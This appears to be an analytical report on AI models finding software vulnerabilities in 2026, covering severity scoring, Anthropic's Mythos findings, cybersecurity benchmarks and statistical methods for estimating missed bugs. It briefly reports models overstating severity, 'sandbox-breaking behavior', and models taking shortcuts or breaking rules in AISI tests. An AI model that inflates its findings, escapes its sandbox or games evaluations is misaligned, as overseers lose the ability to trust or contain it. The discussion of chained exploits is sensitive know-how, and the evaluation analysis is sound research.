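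About four months passed between Google's find and Anthropic's. If the chance of rediscovery is spread evenly over the year, RAND's rate gives about a 2% chance of a second find within four months, and the higher rates give 5 to 7%. If we instead use the flaw's own history and assume people found it once every 18 years on average, the chance is also about 2%. If better tools had raised the rate to one find every six months, the chance would be about 49%.

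This seems to favour better tools by a wide margin, but the EDK II case became news partly because two companies had made the same find. AI systems reported thousands of vulnerabilities in 2026. Even at RAND's rate, 100 of them would produce about two rediscoveries within four months, so one pair can't show that the rate has risen. Measuring the rate would require knowing how many finds had no second discoverer. 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays Anthropic's forecast that AI systems will find the same flaws more and more often. The forecast is plausible because many teams now run similar models over the same popular projects.

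The two discoveries help to choose between two explanations of why an 18-year-old flaw was found in 2026. If one model had an ability that all others lacked, only its owner should have found the flaw, whereas a general improvement in tools should lead several teams to such flaws at around the same time. Google found this flaw with a different family of models four months before Anthropic did, so Anthropic's unreleased model was not necessary. A third possibility is that the attention the package had recently received mattered more than the tools, but that wouldn't favour Anthropic's model over Google's either.

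A shared find does not show that two tools are equally good, because one team may still find ten times as many flaws as the other. The size of the overlap would be more informative, and ecologists have a simple method for using it. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 60, and 12 are the same. The first team found 12 of the second team's 60, or 20%. If that is also its success rate for the whole program, its 40 finds are 20% of the total, so the program contains about 200 flaws that such tools can find. By the same reasoning, the second team found 30% of them.

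The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than any other flaw. But both tools probably find the easy flaws first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of 200 too low. A large overlap would suggest that the tools find mostly the same flaws, while a small one would mean that each finds flaws the other misses or that many remain undiscovered. News reports of the EDK II case describe only the flaw that Google and Anthropic both found, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the two companies' findings overlap.

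## How serious are the old bugs?

Companies that announce long-dormant bugs usually stress a bug's potential harm as well as its age. Anthropic's argument requires only that a bug be real and hard to find, not that it be severe. But severity affects how strongly a bug's long survival suggests that it was hard to find. A reviewer who notices a minor bug may not bother to report it, whereas someone who sees a way to take over a server will probably report it or exploit it.

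### How a CVSS score is built

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) lists the eight questions a scorer answers under CVSS version 3.1. Four concern how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern how far the attacker can read data, alter data or stop the system from working. The eighth, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

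Each answer has a numerical weight. When the damage stays within the component, the formula has two parts:

ease = 8.22 × position × conditions × access × user action

effect = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a serious loss, 0.22 for a limited one and 0 for none. If there is any effect at all, the score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The table gives the results for attacks over a network that need no special conditions and no action by a victim:

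| What the attacker gains | Account needed | Effect | Ease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | None | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| Full control | Ordinary account | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| A crash only | None | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Other people's data only | Ordinary account | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |

Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, and anything lower as low.

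None of the eight questions is about how hard the flaw was to find, and the one about conditions covers only carrying out the attack. A missing length check that a student could spot scores 9.8 if it gives full control to anyone on the network, and a flaw that took an expert months to find may score 3.

CVSS is also "not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring guidance of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The base score does not reflect how many people use the software or whether anyone is attacking it. When a vendor withholds details, NVD's staff assume the worst, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10.0. Scores from different CVSS versions are also hard to compare, because NVD notes that version 4.0 determines severity by a different method. PHP's 9.2 is on version 4.0, and the scores below are on version 3.1.

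### Four finds and their records

Carlini and colleagues describe the bugs they found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. *Squidbleed (CVE-2026-47729)* describes a flaw that Calif found with Claude Mythos Preview in Squid, a program that fetches web pages on behalf of a network's users. Calif dates the flaw to 1997, hence its publicised age of 29 years.

| Software | Finder's description | Maintainers' description | Score |
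|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Crashes any machine that responds over TCP | Invalid packets could crash the kernel | None in either account |
| FFmpeg | Not critical, and hard to exploit | — | None in the finder's account |
| Squid | "Heartbleed's ancient cousin" | A trusted client can read stray memory through a misbehaving file server | 6.5, medium |
| FreeBSD | Full control for an unauthenticated attacker | Full control for an authenticated user | 8.8, high |

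Anthropic and the OpenBSD maintainers agree that an attacker could use the OpenBSD bug to crash a machine, and neither describes a way to take control of one. OpenBSD (2026) issued the fix on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. OpenBSD labels each fix as either security or reliability. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* notes that this one was labelled reliability, and questions whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic presented it.

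That label makes the flaw sound milder than a CVSS score would. A crash that anyone on the network can cause matters to people who depend on the machine, and the CVSS formula scores it 7.5, which is high. Linux's developers gave that score to a networking flaw with the same inputs to the formula, although SUSE, which distributes Linux, scored the same flaw 5.5.

The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the reserved memory, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be challenging to turn that into a working attack. Another FFmpeg flaw of the same age was much worse. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog disclosed a 16-year-old error in a different video decoder that could let a malicious file run an attacker's code. InfoQ calls the error critical, but its score of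 8.8 falls in the "high" severity band. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8461* (2026) shows that JFrog also issued the CVE entry, so the score comes from the company that found the flaw.

The Squid bug is harder to exploit than Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that Calif's headline evokes. Heartbleed became famous in 2014 because anyone on the Internet could use it to read memory from a vulnerable server. Calif stresses that the Squid bug affects every version of Squid in the default configuration. But Jeffries (2026), in *Squid CVE-2026-47729 and CVE-2026-50012*, writes for the project that the attacker must be a "trusted client", meaning someone with permission to use the proxy, and must reach a misbehaving file server through it. OSV's *CVE-2026-47729* (2026) gives the bug a severity score of 6.5. The same leak would score 7.5 if it needed no prior access. Thousands of people may have that access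 on a university network, so the condition limits the danger much less there than on a network with few users.

The accounts of the FreeBSD flaw conflict more directly. In the public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), the severity score is 8.8 and the attacker needs an ordinary account. The score comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, not from FreeBSD. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who starts as "an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet". Removing only the account requirement raises the score to 9.8, which several models also proposed when testers showed them the faulty function.

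FreeBSD's wording helps explain the discrepancy. Its developers wrote that a client can trigger the memory error without logging in, but also that "an authenticated user" who can send packets to the file server can take over the kernel. CISA last updated its entry on 2 April, five days before Anthropic explained how an attacker could take over the kernel without logging in. Anthropic had a working attack, so an attacker probably doesn't need an account on the servers it describes. Even so, Anthropic's dashboard rates the flaw high, not critical.

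GCVE's copy of the record also includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability. On 26 May, EPSS estimated that the FreeBSD flaw had about a 0.2% chance of being exploited within 30 days, lower than its estimate for about 58% of vulnerabilities. So attackers can be unlikely to exploit a flaw even when it would give them complete control of a machine.

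### How far scorers disagree

Some differences between scores come from the scorers. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four security problems each, drawn from common types that are often disputed. On each flaw where the researchers compared answers about scope, about 60% of scorers thought the damage stayed within the flawed component and 40% thought it spread. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better.

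Attacks that use malicious files are particularly hard to score. For a memory error in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% of scorers treated the attack as local, because the victim opens the file on their own computer, while 40% treated it as a network attack, because the file usually arrives over the Internet. The official guidance favours "local" for Acrobat but "network" for a similar flaw in Google Chrome. The same ambiguity applies to FFmpeg's flaws. JFrog chose "network" for the flaw it found, and "local" would have lowered the score from 8.8 to 7.8.

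People also change their own scores over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same problems, one a genuine vulnerability and the other a weakness that does no damage by itself. Of the 59, 68% put at least one problem in a different severity band, and only 34 (58%) put the genuine vulnerability in the same band as before. The researchers had picked examples that people scored inconsistently the first time, so agreement on ordinary vulnerabilities is probably higher.

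A one-band difference between a company's severity rating and the official one is, by itself, weak evidence of exaggeration. The FreeBSD case is more informative because the disagreement is about a specific fact, whether the attacker needs an account.

### Anthropic's check on 198 reports

Anthropic had outside contractors compare its model's severity ratings with their own. Carlini and colleagues report that the contractors agreed exactly on 89% of 198 reports and were within one level on 98%, which leaves about four reports where they differed by more. They do not report whether the contractors' ratings were higher or lower than the model's when the two differed.

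Contractors agreed with the model much more often than Wunder's participants agreed with their own earlier ratings. This may be because most of Anthropic's bugs were memory errors with a demonstration, and professional reviewers examined them carefully. Wunder's participants typically spent about five minutes on an assessment in their daily work. The contractors may also have seen the model's rating before choosing their own, which would have made agreement easier. Carlini and colleagues don't describe the procedure in enough detail to tell.

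The agreement rates also depend on which reports were reviewed. Anthropic sends the bugs that look most severe to human reviewers first, so the 198 probably had mostly high and critical ratings. If the model and the reviewers used only those two ratings, they could never differ by more than one level. Exact agreement can also be common by chance. To use invented numbers, if the model and the reviewers each rated 90% of reports high and 10% critical at random, they would agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The 89% exact agreement is therefore hard to judge without the mix of ratings, which Anthropic did not publish.

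Two companies that tested Mythos Preview were less satisfied with how it judged severity. XBOW (2026), which sells automated security testing, found the model extremely powerful for auditing source code but wrote that it "tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings". XBOW also found it too literal and conservative at times, so it did not always err by overstating. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings on different runs. Tenable sells conventional scanning tools and uses this variation to argue that customers still need them. Neither company gives a rate of overstated ratings to compare with Anthropic's 89%.

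### From 198 reports to thousands of severe bugs

Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the agreement found in the check held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. They acknowledged that they could not be certain of the ratings. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing the same day and stated, without the condition, that the model had found thousands of zero-days, "many of them critical".

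If the 198 reports were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 84% and 93%. But the sample was not random, which adds more uncertainty than sampling error does. The reports that looked most severe may also have been the clearest cases, and if so, the model's ratings would be less reliable for the rest.

Even if reviewers upheld only half of 1,000 critical ratings, 500 critical vulnerabilities would remain. Only a very large error would reduce the total to a handful, so the claim that Anthropic had found hundreds of severe flaws is better supported than the claim that it had found over a thousand critical ones.

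Later figures mostly concern whether the findings were real. TechRadar reported in May that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that independent reviewers had confirmed 90% of those they assessed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the underlying figures for open-source projects for 22 May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates from 281 projects and found that 1,726 were real. A confirmed bug can still be minor, so a 90% confirmation rate does not mean that 90% of the severity ratings were right.

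### What maintainers made of the ratings

Maintainers are well placed to judge severity because they know how people use their software and which errors an attacker can reach. By 22 May they had received 1,596 of the reports and acknowledged 1,451, according to Help Net Security, but only 97 fixes and 88 published advisories had followed. These totals do not include how many severity ratings the maintainers raised, lowered or rejected. A maintainer can acknowledge a report without accepting its severity rating, and an advisory may be missing only because a volunteer was busy.

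The best evidence from a single project comes from curl, whose security team accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities in the first Mythos Preview report. By November, Anthropic and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, largely agreed that the new findings in curl were minor. But curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, so its results can't show what share of the thousands of other findings would be downgraded.

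Testing whether an attack works can also lower a bug's severity rating. In Linux, Mythos Preview found memory errors that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because of the kernel's several layers of defence. Someone who scored those errors by type alone might have given them 9.8.

### Bugs that deserve more than their score

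Scoring each bug separately can underestimate the danger. In Linux, one flaw often gives an attacker only one forbidden action, such as reading a little of the kernel's memory or writing to it blindly. A flaw that reveals memory locations may look minor, but an attacker can use it to aim a second flaw that allows writing. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two to four Linux vulnerabilities into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

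Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies outside Anthropic, also reported that the model chained low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks, according to a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. If models make such combinations easy, maintainers have more reason to fix bugs they would once have left alone. A bug's age and individual severity score also don't measure the skill needed to combine it with others.

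A human reviewer can underrate a single bug too. Carlini and colleagues admit they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable if they had only read the source code, because a standard defence normally stops that kind of error. The defence did not apply to this function, and they learned that only because the model built a working attack.

The most serious underrated bug was in PHP. People had passed over it twice, but it turned out to let an attacker without an account run code on almost any server that used PHP. Constantin reports that the project called updating "the only safe choice", and that the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline before the patches were ready. The foundation behind Wikipedia took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes'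 *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

The evidence of actual attacks is less clear than some headlines implied. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) relies on an attempt that Amazon recorded four days before the patches. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) notes that Amazon could not determine whether that attempt would work against real systems. Booth (2026) reports in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that details leaked online and attempts surged while researchers raced to patch the flaw.

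Governments and website operators had no product to promote when they took servers offline, so their response is better evidence of severity than the headline claims of whoever found the bug. It does not show that the bug was hard to notice. In PHP, proving that an attacker could use the bug was harder than noticing it.

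## Which tests would measure the skill better?

A bug's age and severity are weak evidence of how hard it was to find. A more direct test of a model's skill is to give it a set of programs, count the bugs it finds and misses, and compare its results with those of other searchers on the same programs. The table lists five requirements for such a test and the objection each one addresses.

| Requirement | Objection it answers |
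|---|---|
| Testers choose the programs before the search | A company may search many programs and describe only those where its model did well |
| They count every run | A find looks cheap if its price leaves out the runs that failed |
| They report false positives and misses | A model that calls every function faulty will catch every bug, and one that finds 100 bugs may have missed 1,000 |
| They give every method the same budget | A model may find more only because somebody paid for more searching |
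| They use bugs the model cannot have read about | A model may remember the answer or a sibling fix |

To count false positives, testers need a definition of a vulnerability. Spring points out that whether something is a vulnerability depends on a system's security policy, the rules about what people may do with it. A name server that answers queries from strangers is faulty in one organisation and working as intended in another. The definition makes a large difference to the results for curl, whose lead developer accepted 41 of 45 reports from Anthropic's scanning service as real problems. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The scanner would score about 91% if testers counted all real problems and 44% if they counted only vulnerabilities.

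If the score depends on severity, someone other than the model has to rate the severity. Help Net Security describes 27 Mythos Preview findings in which the model got the severity wrong for 14, rating 13 of those too high.

An equal budget can mean equal money, time or steps. Cheng and colleagues explain that ExploitBench runs every model in the same scaffold for at most 300 steps, which isolates the effect of the model. ExploitGym gives each model two hours in the scaffold its developer recommends, which is closer to comparing finished products.

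### Older and newer models on the same kernel

Carlini compared several generations of Claude on the Linux kernel. His best-known find there, made with Claude Opus 4.6, is a 23-year-old flaw in NFS file sharing. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, the server copies its last reply to a client into a block of memory whose size a programmer chose in 2003. The block was large enough for the replies it had to hold then, but the programmer noted that support for locking files would follow soon. A reply about a locked file can be much longer and overflow the block. Carlini presented this bug at a conference because finding it takes detailed knowledge of how NFS works, not just a search for common patterns.

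He then tried to reproduce his results with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were only a few months older than Opus 4.6. They found a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. The NFS flaw was equally old for all three models, so this difference is much better evidence of progress than the flaw's age.

The size of the difference is uncertain. The article gives no counts, and testing the older models on bugs that Opus 4.6 found favours Opus 4.6. Suppose the kernel contains 1,000 bugs, and a search has a 30% chance of finding each one with Opus 4.6 and a 15% chance with an older model. Opus 4.6 finds 300 bugs, and the older model finds about 45 of those 300. Opus 4.6 looks almost seven times as good, although it is only twice as good. A second search with Opus 4.6 would reveal the problem, because it would find only about 90 of the original 300.

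Carlini had also not confirmed most of his finds. He said he had not had time to check several hundred Linux crashes, and the article's author could trace only five vulnerabilities that he had fixed or reported. His own career provides a rough human baseline. He said he had never found a remotely exploitable memory error of this kind in Linux before using the model, and had found several with it. He did not say how many hours he had spent looking without it.

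### A thousand projects, one run each

Anthropic's crash test on OSS-Fuzz projects meets more of the requirements, because Carlini and colleagues counted every run, one for each of about 7,000 entry points in a thousand projects. Grade 1 is a basic crash and grade 5 is full control of the program:

| Worst crash in the run | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
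| Grade 1 or 2 | About 250 to 275 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Grade 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 | A handful |
| Grade 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused crashes at more than twice as many entry points as either older model. Ten cases of full control is a small number, but two equally able models would split ten successes this unevenly only about one time in 500.

Anthropic designed and ran this test, and did not give a fuzzer the same budget. Fuzzing records give a rough idea of what a fuzzer might have found. In the data that Shirai and colleagues collected, a daily session on a long-established project finds a bug about 2.19% of the time, so one more day of fuzzing on a thousand projects would find bugs in about 22 of them. Mythos Preview's 600 or so crashes probably involve far more than 22 projects. But a day of fuzzing may cost much less than the seven model runs that an average project received,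 and some of the milder crashes may be bugs that fuzzers had already reported but nobody had fixed.

The test also can't measure how many bugs a model misses, because nobody knows how many of the 7,000 entry points have one. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a revised version with about 830 entry points with known crashing inputs, from 228 projects. A run that finds nothing is therefore more likely to be a real miss. The model still gets no clue about where the flaw is.

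| Model | Runs that found a memory error | Runs that reached full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models are equally good at finding errors here, since differences of about one percentage point over 830 runs could be due to chance. They differ only in what they can do with an error after finding it. The higher success rates can't be compared with those in the April test, because Anthropic kept only entry points where something was known to crash. That choice favours bugs that an input-generating tool can trigger, which may be why the newer models are no better at finding them.

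Mozilla's experience suggests that newer models are still getting better at finding bugs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead on the results in Firefox. He said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and Grinstead did not say whether the two campaigns had equal budgets.

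### Planted bugs

Testers can count misses exactly if they plant the bugs themselves. The US defence research agency DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers inserted bugs into real open-source programs, and teams built automated systems to find and repair them. In the final, the systems together found 54 planted bugs, roughly four-fifths of the total. They also found 18 bugs that the organisers had not planted, but nobody knows how many others of that kind they missed.

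An AI that scores well on planted bugs may not do as well on old natural ones. In *Mutation Analysis*, Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) warn that engineers who insert bugs are biased about which mistakes are possible and where they occur, and that automatic tools can plant only the types of bug they were built for. Old natural bugs have also been through years of use, review and fuzzing, unlike planted ones.

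Suppose a system finds 95% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones. If 80% of the bugs planted in a program are easy, the system finds 80% of all the planted ones. If only 10% of the program's long-dormant bugs are easy, it finds about 28% of those.

Using real bugs from public records causes other distortions. Gopinath and colleagues point out that these collections contain bugs people already know how to detect, so they can penalise a tool that finds new kinds. They also contain few bugs that popular fuzzers find easily, because developers fix those before release. A tool that finds only what the fuzzer AFL misses may therefore get a score that overstates its overall ability.

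They recommend mutation analysis instead. In this method, software makes one small change at a time throughout a program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and testers see which changes a tool detects. The results depend less on which bugs a person thinks to plant. Some changes are "stubborn", meaning that a fuzzer runs the altered code without detecting a problem. The FFmpeg flaw survived in the same way. Testers could fuzz the altered programs for a long time, keep only the stubborn changes that create a vulnerability, and give those to a model. They would then have a known number of artificial bugs that had survived heavy fuzzing. However, single small changes would not imitate the OpenBSD flaw well, because it depends on several mistakes working together.

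Planting new bugs in famous software also does not fully prevent leakage. A model that has memorised the original code may notice that a line has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, found memorisation in its own test of Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the published repair. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

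### Benchmarks in late 2026

CyberGym, one of the best-known benchmarks, tests whether models can trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs. *Section 3*, a copy of part of an Anthropic system card, gives scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The Neowin article *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the leading models were within four points of each other by June 2026. Anthropic has since dropped the test as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

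More recent results come mostly from companies that build or test models. Pogorelec reports scores from Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, and Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) ranks models by how well they find and patch bugs. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's figures for ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes results on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems with no planted flaws.

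| Test | Task | Recent results | Does it separate the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8% | No |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find a published flaw | Claude Mythos 5.2 89.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 81.3% | Yes, with little room left |
| CyberBench | Find and patch a flaw | Wonder 80.4%, GPT-6 Sol 78.0%, Gemini 4 Argon 77.9% | Barely |
| ExploitBench, original flaws | Attack a known flaw | GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% | Not above Astra's level |
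| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Attack a known flaw | GPT-6 Astra 39.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5% | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Attack a known flaw | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4% | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | Break into a real system | GPT-6 Astra left most Medium and Hard tasks and every Elite task unsolved | Yes |

CVE Rediscovery comes closest to measuring the skill behind the famous finds. It covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities, of which Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 and Opus 5.5 missed about 342. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, a model may have read about many published flaws during training, and the score means little without a count of false positives.

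According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm also found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered were missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Like Carlini's Linux comparison, this one starts from a single model's list of bugs. The other models may have found bugs that Mythos 5.2 missed, and a fair comparison would count those too.

ExploitBench scores depend heavily on the choice of bugs. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original set but 39.0% on bugs from the summer of 2026. Leakage may explain the drop, since people have had longer to publish attacks on the older bugs, but the newer bugs may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the newer set is more useful for comparing models, because Astra scored 3.4 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on it and only 1.3 times as high on the original set.

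FrontierCyber doesn't use planted or preselected flaws, so a success there is close to a real discovery. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days during the test. Failures are harder to interpret, because the target system may have no flaw that would allow the attack.

Close scores are harder to compare when the models differ in price. In Vals AI's figures, a CyberBench test costs $3.66 with Wonder, the top-ranked model, and $1.34 with GPT-6 Sol, which ranks second. A tester could make two attempts with GPT-6 Sol for less than the price of one with Wonder. If a sanitizer can pick out the successful attempt, GPT-6 Sol may be the better choice on an equal budget.

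XBOW compared how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 find flaws in websites, and Mythos Preview did substantially better when both models could only read the code. That test is closer to searching old software than the main tests of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which measure how well a model can attack a simulated company network once it already has access. Attacking one of these networks requires 32 steps, which The Decoder reports would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best in a later round, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. AISI notes that the networks have no active defenders. Success on them is also not evidence that a model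 can find an unknown flaw in source code.

Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. The Decoder reports that five models took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's ExploitGym results for Mythos 5.1, the same model wrote the attacks and judged whether they used the intended flaw, so an independent judge would make the results more convincing.

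Most of the tests that still separate the best models measure how well they exploit flaws rather than how well they find them. Epoch AI concluded in mid-2026 that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well AI finds vulnerabilities in source code. It instead looked at the number of vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations, which jumped when Mythos Preview arrived. As with Firefox, the jump reflects both a better model and greater effort.

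Governments also need better tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the strongest models. Keeping the tests secret would help prevent leakage but would also stop outsiders from checking the results.

### A contest between a model, a fuzzer and people

None of these tests compares a model with a fuzzer and a human team on the same code. Such a comparison is hard to make fair. Fuzzing has already led to the removal of the bugs that fuzzers find most easily in current open-source software, so a new fuzzing campaign would be at a disadvantage. Testers could use an old version that still has those bugs, but the model might have read about the fixes.

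Ten companies could lend old programs that they have never fuzzed and whose source code they have never published. The model, the fuzzer and the human team would each get $100,000 to search these programs, without sharing anything. At $20 per model run, $200 per hour for an expert and 5 cents per hour for a processor, that would pay for 5,000 model runs, 500 hours of expert work or 2 million processor-hours (more than 200 years on one processor). The fuzzer's budget would also have to cover the labor of writing harnesses, and the model's budget would have to cover the labor of building its scaffold.

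A panel then checks every report without knowing who sent it, removes duplicates and records the false positives. Suppose it confirms these finds:

| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Model | 200 |
| Fuzzer | 100 |
| Human team | 50 |
| Both model and fuzzer | 40 |
| Both model and human team | 20 |
| Both fuzzer and human team | 10 |
| All three | 4 |

The rows for pairs include the four bugs that all three found. Counting each bug once gives a total of 284. On these numbers, the model is clearly the best single method for the money, but it missed 84 bugs that the fuzzer or the human team found.

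### Estimating the bugs that everyone missed

The ecologists' method for comparing two teams' finds also works here, and gives an estimate of how many bugs nobody found. If two methods find n₁ and n₂ bugs and have m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

The model and the fuzzer give an estimated total of 200 × 100 / 40 = 500 bugs. The model and the human team give 200 × 50 / 20 = 500, and the fuzzer and the human team give 100 × 50 / 10 = 500. By that estimate, all three methods missed the same 216 bugs.

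This estimate assumes that the methods find bugs independently of one another, which is false if two of them work in similar ways. The model and the human team both read code, so they may tend to notice the same mistakes. Suppose they had 40 bugs in common instead of 20, while the model and the fuzzer shared 20 and the fuzzer and the human team shared five. The estimate from the model and the human team would then be 250 bugs, although the three methods had already found at least 285. The other two pairs would each give 1,000. When the estimates disagree this much, testers have reason not to trust any single one.

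Agreement between the pairs does not prove independence, because all three methods may find the easy bugs first. For example, a set of programs might have 100 easy bugs and 300 hard ones. The model finds 80% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 110. The human team finds 40% and 2%, for a total of 46. Even if the model and the team work independently within each category, they will have about 33 bugs in common, almost all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 153, less than half the true 400. Testers would think the two methods had missed about 30 bugs, when they had missed 277.

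The formula can also give too high a total. If a fuzzer mostly finds memory errors and a model mostly finds mistakes in a program's logic, they will have few bugs in common, which raises the estimate. Small overlaps are unreliable even when both methods find the same kinds of bugs. If chance had reduced the overlap between the fuzzer and the human team from ten to six, their estimate would have risen from 500 to 833.

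Overlap among the three methods' findings cannot reveal bugs that none of them can detect, so the result estimates only what these methods could find with more effort.

Work on radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, shows both the promise of this approach and a practical obstacle. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the project's maintainer received early access to OpenAI's Daybreak security service and fixed all the bugs it had found, then received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, none of which turned out to be a false positive. OpenAI's service had evidently missed many bugs, or later changes had introduced new ones. But the overlap between the two searches had to be close to zero, because the maintainer had fixed the first set of bugs before the second search began. To measure the real overlap, someone would have to run Anthropic's scanner on the version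 of radare2 from before those fixes, using a model that had not been trained on them.
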